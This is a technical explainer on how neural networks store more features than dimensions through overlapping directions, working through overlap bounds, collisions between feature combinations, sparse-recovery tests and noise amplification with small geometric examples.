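# Feature interference in compressed representations: how shared dimensions lose information and how networks read features back

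## Features, directions and shared dimensions

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers and transforms that list from layer to layer. The list at a given layer is the input's latent vector, written h, and its fixed length m is the number of dimensions. Researchers describe the contents of h in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "mentions a dog" or "is in French". Each feature has a value, which is zero when the property is absent. A feature is active on an input when its value is not zero.

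A text can have far more properties worth recording than a layer has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data whose features they knew in advance. They found that such a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The representation is then compressed, meaning that the number of features, d, exceeds the number of dimensions, m. The overlap causes interference, so other features affect any reading of one feature, whether by a researcher or by the next layer of the network. In some cases, two quite different inputs produce the same latent vector.

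### The latent vector as a sum

The standard account of how features share a latent vector is additive. Each feature i has a feature direction w_i, itself a list of m numbers, and the network adds that direction to the latent vector in proportion to the feature's value f_i:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + ... + f_d w_d

An absent feature adds nothing to the latent vector. The step from feature values to latent vector is linear, but the features themselves, as Elhage and colleagues point out, are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and a network may need several layers to compute one. In a trained network, the latent vector is only approximately the sum of the features' contributions, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and its applications, adds a residual term for whatever the listed features leave out.

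The overlap of two feature directions is their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When the directions are at right angles, the overlap is zero and the value of one feature has no effect on a reading taken along the other's direction. Ideally, all the directions would be at right angles to each other, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m such directions. If one direction in a set of nonzero, mutually perpendicular directions were a weighted sum of the others, its inner product with itself would be a weighted sum of its inner products with the others, which are all zero. But the inner product of a nonzero vector with itself is positive, so no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. In a space of m dimensions, a set with this property contains at most m vectors.

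When d exceeds m, at least one pair of directions must overlap, but Shi and colleagues note that some features may still have a direction at right angles to all the others.

### Traces and collisions

Three features in two dimensions can illustrate the effect of overlap. Let "mentions a dog" have the direction (1, 0), "is in French" the direction (0, 1), and "asks a question" the direction (0.6, 0.8). All three directions have length 1. The first two are at right angles, and the third overlaps the dog direction by 0.6 and the French direction by 0.8.

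A readout is a rule that turns a latent vector back into feature values. The most obvious one takes the inner product of h with each feature's own direction. With every active feature at value 1, it gives these readings:

| Active features | Latent vector | Reading for "dog" | Reading for "French" | Reading for "question" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| French | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
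| question | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| dog and French | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

A French sentence that mentions a dog and asks nothing gets a higher reading for "question" than an actual question does. The general formula shows where the excess comes from. The reading for feature i is

(w_i · w_i) f_i + the sum of (w_i · w_j) f_j over all other features j

where the dot stands for the inner product. The first term is the signal. The second is the interference, the contribution of the other active features, each weighted by its overlap with feature i. In the bottom row of the table the signal for "question" is zero and the interference is 0.6 + 0.8.

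These errors are traces, and a better readout can remove them. If each of the three features can only be 0 or 1, the eight possible combinations produce eight different latent vectors. A readout that looks the vector up in a list of the eight gets every value right.

If the values can instead lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a "dog" value of 0.6 and a "French" value of 0.8 together produce the latent vector (0.6, 0.8), which a question also produces on its own. This is a collision, meaning that two different sets of feature values produce the same latent vector, so no readout can tell them apart. It arises because the range of permitted values has changed, while the directions are the same as before. Working out what a representation has lost therefore requires knowing which combinations of values occur, as well as the directions.

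Sparsity matters because it makes features less likely to be active together. Features are sparse when few of them are active on any one input. The usual measures are p, the chance that a given feature is active, and k, the number active at once. If two features are each active on one input in a hundred, independently of each other, they are both active on one input in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues argue that, for this reason, sparsity can make the benefits of overlap outweigh the interference, with the help of nonlinear functions that filter out small amounts of it. Sparsity alone does not remove the interference. The first three rows of the table have only one active feature each, yet every one contains a false reading for an absent feature. Shi and colleagues make the same point about linear readouts in general, which only take weighted sums of the entries of h and add a constant.

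### What counts as superposition

Elhage and colleagues used the word "superposition" for a representation with more features than dimensions. That leaves open whether anyone could get the features back out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, set a stricter test with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if:

1. the direction of every feature in the set overlaps that of at least one other feature in the set, and
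2. a readout exists that recovers the value of each feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

They measure accuracy by the coefficient of determination, R². For each feature, R² is 1 minus the ratio of the reading's mean squared error to the variance of the feature's value. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and always guessing the feature's average, without using the latent vector, gives a score of 0. The second condition requires a score of at least 1 − ε for every feature, where ε is a tolerance chosen beforehand. With ε = 0.05, the mean squared error may be at most 5% of the variance.

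The dog, French and question features meet both conditions when their values are 0 or 1. If the values vary continuously and independently, the second condition fails at any tight tolerance, because a simple sum cannot preserve three such values in two numbers. Prieto and colleagues also distinguish linear superposition, where a linear readout is accurate enough, from non-linear superposition, where only a non-linear readout is. A claim that features are in superposition is incomplete unless it specifies the features, the distribution of their values, the tolerance and the permitted readouts.

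The definition averages error over inputs, so a representation can satisfy it and still give a badly wrong reading on a rare combination of features. That average may be the wrong measure for someone monitoring a network for rare events. The definition also includes sets with no more features than dimensions, since directions can overlap even when there is room to keep them apart. Shi and colleagues therefore separately count how many features a readout can recover per dimension. Only a figure above 1 shows that the network has more recoverable features than directions at right angles would allow.

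### Neurons with several meanings

The first condition concerns directions, not neurons. A neuron here is a single entry of the latent vector. Many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. A polysemantic neuron does not by itself indicate interference, and Shi and colleagues give a small example that shows why.

Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a space of two neurons, so each neuron holds the value of one feature. If the features have the values 3 and 1, the neurons hold 3 and 1. Turning both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), changes the neurons' values to about 1.41 and 2.83, and each neuron now responds to both features. The inner product of the new directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the features do not overlap or interfere. Taking the inner product of the latent vector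 with each new direction gives back 3 and 1. No information is lost, and this pair of features fails the first condition for superposition.

Whether such a rotation affects the network depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues observe that applying an invertible linear transformation to word embeddings (the vectors a language model uses to represent words), and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives a model that computes exactly the same thing, so the individual entries of an embedding have no special status. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of networks, place the residual stream in the same category. This is the running vector to which each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, adds its output. Other layers apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers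 with zero, to each neuron separately. In those layers a rotation would change the result, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents.

A neuron can respond to several features for more than one reason. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. The random starting weights happen to tie several features to one neuron, and training keeps them tied. The labels that people attach to neurons are also doubtful evidence. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the inputs with the strongest responses and found coherent patterns for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. Superposition is well established in toy models, where researchers put the features in themselves, but Barez and colleagues conclude that it is still a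 hypothesis for large language models.

### How far the directions can be trusted

Everything so far assumes that a feature has a direction. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and there is a good deal of evidence for it. Early evidence came from word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is close to the step from "man" to "woman". Templeton and colleagues later found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. When they increased that feature's value, the model's output shifted towards the bridge. There is also reason to expect directions because most of the arithmetic in a network consists of linear maps, and a linear map can pick out a direction with little computation.

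The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to any. The choice has practical effects, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Nanda and colleagues used linear readouts to try to recover the state of the board from a network trained on records of Othello games. Accuracy was 62 to 75% when the features were "black stone" and "white stone", and 99% when they were "my stone" and "your stone". The first result alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the network does not store the board linearly.

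Some features do resist the description however one defines them. Lee and colleagues list several:

- Csordás and colleagues found recurrent networks that store the position of a token (a word or piece of a word) in concentric shells, like the layers of an onion.
- Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two language models.
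- Kantamneni and Tegmark found spirals for the numbers that language models use in two-digit addition.

The circles affect the models' behaviour. Shi and colleagues report that replacing the two-dimensional part of the latent vector containing the circle changed the answers on two test tasks, although they add that a circle could also arise from one-direction features that are correlated and compressed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes curved arrangements for a range of continuous concepts and shows that moving a latent vector along such a curve, for instance from the centre of one weekday's cluster to another's, steers the model smoothly. *Relational Composition* (2024) suggests that a search for single meaningful vectors may also miss relations between features, for instance if a network uses a reference or tag to record which adjective belongs to which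 noun.

How damaging this is depends on how strong a claim one makes. Smith separated a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well over a useful range of values. The weak version is enough for studying interference between named features. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute it, because any feature that isn't a direction can be excluded from the "some". They want every claim to specify the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data. That seems the right rule for claims about interference too, since the overlap measured at one layer can't be assumed to hold at another.

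### The order of work

Reading features out of a compressed representation, or deciding how far to trust a network's own reading of them, can be done in stages. Once the directions are known, the first stage is to measure how much they overlap, and the second is to find the latent vectors that can be read in more than one way. Those two results narrow the choice of readout. The next stage is to predict which features training will store, which it will make share dimensions and which it will drop. This prediction is then corrected for features that tend to occur together, whose interference can even help a reading. The last stage is to consider the errors that build up when later layers compute on imperfect readings.

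Interference is harder to test for in a trained model, because its features are not labeled. The tests start from candidate directions, and if none have been supplied, researchers have to find them from the latent vectors. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to approximate each latent vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

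## Measuring how much feature directions overlap

If the feature directions are known, their overlap can be measured with the Gram matrix, a table of the inner products of every pair. For d feature directions, it has d rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is w_i · w_j, so the diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the directions. If the columns of a matrix W are the feature directions, the Gram matrix is WᵀW, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns.

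Overlap depends on the lengths of the directions as well as the angles between them. Halving the length of every direction divides every overlap by four but leaves the angles unchanged, so a fair comparison needs directions of the same length. The bounds below assume unit directions (length 1).

### From the table to a reading

In a trained network, a reading along feature i's own direction contains the signal, the interference, and a third part, w_i · ξ, from the residual ξ. Row i of the Gram matrix contains every weight in the signal and the interference, but no information about the residual. The row's weights also apply only to a tied readout, which reuses the feature directions. Shi and colleagues point out that a readout with its own directions v_i has the weights v_i · w_j instead, so the same representation can produce different interference under a different readout.

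Five unit directions in two dimensions, 72 degrees apart like the corners of a regular pentagon, have this Gram matrix:

| | w_1 | w_2 | w_3 | w_4 | w_5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| w_2 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| w_3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| w_4 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 |
| w_5 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |

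Suppose feature 1 has the value 1, feature 3 has the value 0.5, and the residual contributes 0.1. The reading for feature 1 is 1 − 0.405 + 0.1, or about 0.70.

Elhage and colleagues summarise a row by adding the squares of its off-diagonal entries. In the pentagon, each row gives 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 1.5, and the five rows together give 7.5. They interpret a row sum of 1 or more as evidence that some group of other features can produce as strong a reading as the feature itself. This is too pessimistic for the pentagon if values lie between 0 and 1, because features 2 and 5 can then add at most 0.618 to the reading for feature 1, while features 3 and 4 can subtract up to 1.618. Squaring discards the sign, which matters a good deal when the readout cuts off negative readings.

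### The least possible overlap

No five unit directions in a plane have a smaller total than 7.5. For d unit directions in m dimensions, with d at least m, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs sum to at least

d(d − m)/m

The proof uses the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular axes. For any symmetric matrix, the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries. Here the diagonal consists of d ones, so the eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them differ from zero, because the directions lie in a space of m dimensions. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so the smallest possible sum here comes from m eigenvalues of d/m each, whose squares add up to d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d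 − m)/m for the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries.

The pentagon's eigenvalues are 2.5, 2.5, 0, 0 and 0. Their squares sum to 12.5, and subtracting 5 for the diagonal gives 7.5. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) gives the same bound with the diagonal included, and notes that only a unit-norm tight frame meets it, which is a set of unit directions spread so evenly that their squared inner products with any unit vector sum to d/m.

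A minimal total can still include very bad pairs. The four directions (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1) have a total squared overlap of 4, exactly the minimum for four directions in a plane, yet they consist of two identical pairs. It is therefore worth recording the largest overlap too, ignoring its sign. There are d(d − 1) ordered pairs, so the mean squared overlap is at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), and the largest squared overlap cannot be below the mean. Taking the square root gives the Welch bound:

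largest overlap ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

The pentagon's largest overlap, 0.809, is the smallest possible for five directions in two dimensions, although the Welch bound is only 0.612. A set of directions meets the Welch bound only if it is a tight frame and all its overlaps have the same size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that d real vectors in m dimensions can do this only if d is at most m(m + 1)/2, which is three in a plane. Mixon, Bajwa and Calderbank (2011), in *Frame Coherence and Sparse Signal Processing*, give a sharper bound for the plane, cos(π/d), which some arrangement attains for every d from 2 upwards. For five directions this is cos 36°, or 0.809, because the size of an overlap depends only on the lines along which the directions lie, and among any five lines through a point, at least two are within 36 degrees of each other.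 A gap between a measured overlap and the Welch bound is therefore evidence that the directions could overlap less only where the bound is attainable.

### Each feature's share of a dimension

The total can be divided among the features. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = (w_i · w_i)² / the sum of (w_i · w_j)² over all features j, including i

For unit directions, D_i is 1 / (1 + the row sum from before). Each pentagon feature gets 1/2.5, or 2/5 of a dimension. Two features with opposite directions get 1/2 each, a feature at right angles to all the others gets 1, and a feature whose direction is zero counts as 0. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call this quantity capacity in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They also interpret it as the squared correlation between a feature's value and its tied reading when the features are uncorrelated,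 with mean zero and equal variance. Under those conditions, a pentagon feature accounts for only 40% of the variance of its own reading.

Elhage and colleagues observed in their toy models that the shares add up to the number of dimensions when the features are packed efficiently. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the sum can never exceed m. Their argument can be put in terms of the rows of the Gram matrix:

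1. Scale row i to length 1. The square of its i-th entry is then D_i.
2. The rows are lists of d numbers, but they all lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions, because the Gram matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues.
3. For a unit vector in that subspace, the square of the i-th entry is at most the squared length of the i-th coordinate axis's projection onto the subspace.
4. These squared lengths, added up over all d axes, equal the dimension of the subspace. To see this, pick perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The squared length for axis i is the sum of their squared i-th entries, and each vector's squared entries sum to 1.

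The five pentagon shares sum to 2, so the arrangement fully uses both dimensions. The dog, French and question directions from the earlier example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), have shares of 0.74, 0.61 and 0.50. These sum to 1.85, so they leave some of that space unused. Their total squared overlap is 2, while the minimum for three directions in two dimensions is 1.5. Their largest overlap is 0.8, but three directions can be arranged so that the largest is 0.5.

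Scherlis and colleagues also propose an alternative share. To compute it, they rotate and rescale the latent space until the directions are spread evenly, then take the squared length of each rescaled direction. For dog, French and question this gives 0.82, 0.68 and 0.50, which sum to exactly 2. The alternative has an advantage for word embeddings because the invertible linear transformations described earlier can change D_i but not this share. Scherlis and colleagues leave open which version is more useful in realistic models.

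### Why high dimensions help

Five directions in two dimensions must overlap substantially, but in thousands of dimensions even directions chosen at random usually overlap very little. Suppose one unit direction is fixed and another is drawn uniformly at random in m dimensions. The random direction's squared inner products with m perpendicular axes, one of which can be the fixed direction, sum to 1. By symmetry they all have the same average, so the mean squared overlap with the fixed direction is 1/m. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is therefore about 0.01 in size.

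When features greatly outnumber dimensions, even the best arrangement has only slightly less overlap than random directions. For d features in m dimensions, the expected total squared overlap of random directions is d(d − 1)/m, and the minimum possible is d(d − m)/m. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the minimum is only about 10% lower. Liu and colleagues measured overlaps in the output matrices of four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), treating each token as a feature, and found that the mean squared overlap roughly follows 1/m. Random directions would give the same result, so this average alone cannot show that training has arranged the tokens well.

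The largest overlap among many random directions is greater than the typical one, but not by much. Mixon and colleagues proved a theorem which implies that the largest overlap among a million random directions in 10,000 dimensions is almost certainly below 0.17.

Allowing a small overlap also makes room for a very large number of directions. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) proves that d unit directions with no overlap larger than t exist in m dimensions whenever m is at least 6 ln(2d)/t². The proof sets each entry of each direction to 1/√m or −1/√m by a fair coin toss. The inner product of two such directions is a sum of m independent terms, each 1/m or −1/m, which mostly cancel. The chance that it exceeds t in size is at most 2e^(−mt²/2), so the chance that any pair exceeds t is below d²e^(−mt²/2). The condition on m makes this bound less than 1, so at least one outcome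 of the coin tosses gives a set with no overlap larger than t.

This last inequality guarantees that 4,096 dimensions have room for about 28,000 directions with no overlap above 0.1. Doubling the number of dimensions squares that count, to roughly 780 million. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering such exponentially large sets in 1993. Because the tolerance t is squared in the exponent, halving it has the same effect on the guarantee as dividing the number of dimensions by four.

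### Where the measurement misleads

The Gram matrix is the same whether two features are active together on every input or on none. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, and there is no residual, the total squared overlap multiplied by that variance is the expected squared error of the tied readings, summed over the features. Shi and colleagues show that in general the error also depends on the covariance of the features.

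In the pentagon, the amount of interference depends strongly on whether features vary together. Suppose every feature has variance 1. If features 2 and 3 vary independently, the interference they cause in the reading for feature 1 has variance 0.309² + 0.809² = 0.75. If they always have the same value, their contributions partly cancel, and the variance falls to (0.309 − 0.809)² = 0.25. Features 3 and 4 both overlap negatively with feature 1, so their contributions reinforce each other when their values are the same. Their interference has variance 1.31 if they are independent and 2.62 if they always have the same value.

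Small overlaps between pairs also do not guarantee that sums of several directions can be told apart. Bandeira, Fickus and colleagues (2012), in *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property*, describe 16 unit directions in six dimensions whose overlaps all have size 1/3. That is exactly the Welch bound, so by the pairwise measure no arrangement could be better. Yet four of the directions, leaving out three entries that are zero in all of them, can be written as

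(1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each divided by √3

These four directions add up to zero, so an input with all four features active at the same value has the same representation as an input with none active. *Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices* (2017) calls such arrangements the "worst of the best" because the largest overlap between any two directions is as small as possible, yet they contain the smallest linearly dependent group that this overlap allows.

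If the largest pairwise overlap is μ, any group of fewer than 1 + 1/μ directions is linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the rest. In the example, this covers every group of three. But separating all combinations of up to k active features requires every group of 2k directions to be independent, because two combinations can involve 2k different features. The Welch bound keeps μ above roughly 1/√m when d is much larger than m, so pairwise overlaps can guarantee separation only up to about √m/2 active features, or 50 in 10,000 dimensions.

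Many sets of directions keep sums of k of them separate for much larger k than can be guaranteed from their pairwise overlaps. Bandeira and colleagues report that random directions, with high probability, keep these sums separate for k up to the order of m divided by a power of log d. This is hard to confirm for a particular set because it requires checking every group of k directions rather than every pair.

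## Finding latent vectors that have more than one reading

The overlap between feature directions determines the size of the interference, but it does not show which latent vectors are ambiguous. That depends on linear dependence. If there are more features than dimensions, some weighted sum of the feature directions is zero, with weights n_1 to n_d that are not all zero:

n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + ... + n_d w_d = 0

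Such a list of weights is a null combination. Adding any multiple of it to the feature values leaves the latent vector unchanged, because it adds zero to the sum. Conversely, if two sets of feature values give the same latent vector, their difference is a null combination. The null combinations therefore account for every collision, provided that the latent vector is exactly the sum of the features' contributions.

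Standard linear algebra software can compute the null combinations from the directions. There are always at least d − m independent ones, so a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features has at least 9,000. Many of the resulting collisions may never happen, because real inputs would have to produce both sets of values. The dog, French and question directions from the first section have the null combination (0.6, 0.8, −1). If every value is 0 or 1, two sets of values can differ only by −1, 0 or 1 in each entry. No nonzero multiple of (0.6, 0.8, −1) has that form, so these features collided only when their values were graded.

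### Three arrangements in a plane

Three small arrangements of unit directions show how much depends on the values that occur.

| Arrangement | Angles | Null combination | On/off combinations that collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 0°, 60°, 120° | w_1 − w_2 + w_3 = 0 | feature 2 alone; features 1 and 3 together |
| Triangle | 0°, 120°, 240° | w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0 | no features; all three |
| Pentagon | 0°, 72°, 144°, 216°, 288° | w_1 − 0.618 w_2 + w_3 = 0, and its rotations | no features; all five |

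If the three features in the fan are, in order, "mentions a dog", "mentions a wolf" and "mentions a forest", a text about a dog in a forest has the same latent vector as a text about a wolf. Each of the other six on/off combinations has its own latent vector.

The best reading of the shared vector depends on how often each cause occurs. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of texts, independently of the others. The chance of a wolf alone is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.0098, and the chance of a dog and a forest without a wolf is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0001. The dog and forest pair is therefore the true cause of the shared vector 1 time in 100. Now suppose half the texts that mention a dog also mention a forest, while each feature is still active on 1% of texts. The chance of the pair without a wolf rises to about 0.005, and the pair becomes the true cause about 1 time in 3.

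Someone monitoring texts for dogs with a readout that always interprets the shared vector as "wolf" would miss 1% of the dogs in the independent case and about half in the correlated case, even though the directions are the same in both. A readout can do slightly better on average by reporting a probability, but its highest possible R² for "dog" still falls from 0.99 to 0.67.

Graded values make the fan more ambiguous. A "dog" value of 0.9 with a "forest" value of 0.7 gives the same latent vector as a "dog" value of 0.2 with a "wolf" value of 0.7. Both readings have two active features, so preferring the reading with fewer active features doesn't rule out either one.

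Shi and colleagues use the triangle to show that different combinations of features can have the same latent vector even when the feature directions are spread as far apart as possible. If the three features are "mentions a cat", "mentions a dog" and "mentions a horse", a text that mentions all three has the latent vector (0, 0), the same as a text that mentions none. If each feature is active on 1% of texts independently, all three occur together once in a million texts, so reading (0, 0) as "none" is almost always right. But if the network often processes lists of farm animals, the latent vectors of those texts contain no trace of the animals.

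With graded values, the triangle loses any amount that all three features share. The values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 give the same latent vector as 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Nothing is lost if no value is negative and at least one of the three features is always absent, because the smallest value must then be zero and the latent vector determines the other two.

In the pentagon, feature 2 lies between features 1 and 3. When features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, their sum is 0.618 times the direction vector of feature 2. If all values are 0 or 1, this sum is 0.382 away from the vector for feature 2 alone, so the two don't collide. No two on/off combinations are closer than that, except none and all five, which share a latent vector. A readout that picks the nearest permitted latent vector therefore always picks the right one if noise moves the vector by less than 0.191.

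If feature 2 can take the value 0.618, the vector does have two readings, but this may be harmless. Features 1 and 3 together give a vector exactly on feature 2's line only if their values are equal, and two independent, continuously varying values are almost never exactly equal. If there is no noise and at most two features are ever active, a reader could therefore safely attribute any vector on that line to feature 2. Once there is noise, nearly equal values are enough to cause confusion. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one pair in ten differs by less than 0.05, which puts the vector within 0.05 of the line.

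Away from the five lines, the pentagon is ambiguous even without noise. These three readings give the same latent vector, up to rounding:

- feature 1 at 0.9 and feature 3 at 0.6
- feature 1 at 0.3 and feature 2 at 0.371
- feature 2 at 0.856 and feature 5 at 0.485

If every pair of features is equally likely and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the three readings have probabilities of about 38%, 24% and 38%. The middle reading is the least likely because the directions of features 1 and 2 are closer to a right angle than those of the other two pairs. The latent vectors of features 1 and 2 therefore spread over a larger area, and fewer of them fall near any given point. A readout must produce one of the three readings, and which one depends on assumptions that can't be derived from the latent vector.

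### Tests for a unique reading

With many features, nobody can check every combination. If there are 10,000 features and up to five are active, two readings can differ in as many as ten features, and there are about 3 × 10³³ groups of ten. Signal processing researchers have worked on the same problem because they often want to describe a signal as a sum of a few elements from a large set. The standard results go back to *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003).

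Their main test uses the spark, which is the smallest number of directions that form a linearly dependent group. If a latent vector has a reading with fewer active features than half the spark, every other reading has more active features. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give a short proof:

1. Suppose two different sets of values, f and g, give the same latent vector. Their difference f − g is a null combination.
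2. The directions with nonzero weights in a null combination are linearly dependent, so there are at least as many of them as the spark.
3. A feature can have a nonzero weight in f − g only if it is active in f or in g. The numbers of active features in f and g therefore add up to at least the spark.
4. If f has fewer than half the spark, g must have more than half.

The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes. Bruckstein and colleagues note that in coding theory, a quantity defined like the spark gives a code's minimum distance, which is the number of positions in which its two closest messages differ. A receiver can correct any number of errors below half that distance.

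If at most k features are active at once and k is below half the spark, no collisions can occur. PlanetMath's *uniqueness of a sparse solution* states the result as an equivalence, so collisions exist as soon as k reaches half the spark. You can construct one by writing the null combination of a smallest dependent group as an equation, with its terms split as evenly as possible between the two sides. In the fan, the spark is 3, and moving "wolf" to the other side gives the collision between "wolf" and "dog and forest". Such a collision may need negative values or values that no input produces. Failing the test is therefore a reason to look at the actual values, but it doesn't prove that the representation is ambiguous in practice.

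The guarantee also depends on knowing how many features are really active. In the fan, "wolf" alone is the reading of its latent vector with the fewest active features, and the test confirms that no other reading has only one. In the correlated example, that reading is still wrong a third of the time, when the text has two active features.

The spark is hard to compute, since it requires a search over groups of directions. Donoho and Elad's weaker test uses the largest overlap μ between unit directions, ignoring its sign, and guarantees a unique sparsest reading if

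k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

The rule in the previous section implies that any group of fewer than 1 + 1/μ directions is linearly independent, so the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. The test allows only k = 1 for the fan and the triangle, where μ is 0.5, and for the pentagon, where μ is 0.809.

The two tests can give very different answers in high dimensions. For a million random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the largest overlap is almost certainly below 0.17, as the previous section reported, which guarantees unique readings for up to three active features. But random directions drawn from a continuous distribution have the largest possible spark, m + 1, with probability 1, which guarantees unique readings for up to 5,000 active features. This second guarantee is of little practical use because it requires a latent vector with no noise.

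Meeting the Welch bound does not guarantee this maximal spark, although Bruckstein and colleagues state that it does. The 16 directions in six dimensions from the previous section meet the bound, but four of them add up to zero, so their spark is 4 rather than 7. The claim would imply unique readings for three active features, but a spark of 4 guarantees them for only one.

### What nonnegative values add

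Both tests allow for negative values. A feature such as "mentions a dog" has no negative values, and excluding them removes some collisions.

Reversing the "wolf" direction in the fan, from 60 to 240 degrees, produces the triangle. The overlaps keep the same sizes and the spark is still 3, so both tests give the same result for the two arrangements. But if values cannot be negative, any two active features in the triangle can be told apart from any other two, while in the fan two active features are enough for a collision. This is because the three weights in the triangle's null combination have the same sign, so moving along it from a reading with two active features either activates the third or makes a value negative. In the fan, the signs differ, so an increase in "wolf" can compensate for a decrease in "dog" and "forest".

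A stricter requirement is that a reading be the only nonnegative one, however many features are active. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) gives a necessary condition. Some vector a must have a positive inner product with every feature direction, which means all the directions lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin (in two dimensions, a line). The inner product of a with the latent vector is then a sum of the feature values with positive weights. The latent vector fixes this sum, so no value can grow without limit.

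The triangle and the pentagon fail this condition because their directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every value does not change the latent vector. The fan satisfies it because the "wolf" direction has inner products of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 with the three directions. *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* (2008), a conference talk, presents a proof that, under the same condition, a sufficiently sparse nonnegative reading is the only nonnegative reading. How sparse it has to be depends on a measure of overlap.

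A latent vector can have more than one nonnegative reading even when only one feature is active. In the fan, the wolf direction lies between the other two, so "wolf" alone has many nonnegative readings, such as all three features at 0.5. "Dog" alone has only one because its direction is at the edge of the fan, and any other reading would need a negative value for either "wolf" or "forest".

An upper limit on the values can also rule out alternative readings. If no value in the triangle can exceed 1, "cat" at 1 with the other features absent has only one reading, because adding the same amount to every value would push "cat" above the limit. "Cat" at 0.6 still has other readings, such as "cat" at 1 with "dog" and "horse" both at 0.4.

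### Noise near a collision

Features with nearly parallel directions can still be read separately, but doing so magnifies noise in the latent vector. Suppose unit vectors w_1 and w_2 are an angle θ apart. To read feature 1 without interference from feature 2, a linear readout needs a vector v with v · w_1 = 1 and v · w_2 = 0. The second equation makes v perpendicular to w_2. The part of w_1 perpendicular to w_2 has length sin θ, so v must have length at least 1/sin θ to satisfy the first equation. If the noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, the readout multiplies that standard deviation by the length of v.

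The noise factor is 1.15 when the two features are 60 degrees apart, 2 at 30 degrees, about 5.8 at 10 degrees and 57 at 1 degree. Most of the added noise is in the difference between the two features' values. At 10 degrees, a readout can recover their sum with almost no extra noise (a factor of 1.004), but the factor for their difference is 11.5. It can therefore be clear from a latent vector that at least one of two similar features is active, but uncertain which one.

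Removing all the interference can increase the total error because it amplifies the noise. A tied reading leaves the noise unchanged but adds cos θ times the value of feature 2. Its mean squared error is lower than that of exact separation when the standard deviation of the noise is greater than sin θ times the root mean square of feature 2's value. If feature 2 is an on/off feature that is active on 1% of inputs and its direction is 10 degrees from feature 1's, the tied reading has the lower error once the standard deviation of the noise exceeds 0.017.

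The same problem can occur in larger groups without being visible in the pairwise angles. If the fan is placed in three dimensions and the "wolf" direction is tilted 10 degrees out of the plane, the three directions become linearly independent, so there is no collision. The overlaps barely change, from 0.5 to 0.49 for the two pairs that include "wolf". Separating any two features multiplies the noise by about 1.15, but if all three can be active, exact separation multiplies it by about 5.8 for each feature. With three features, the noise depends on the angle between each direction and the plane that contains the other two.

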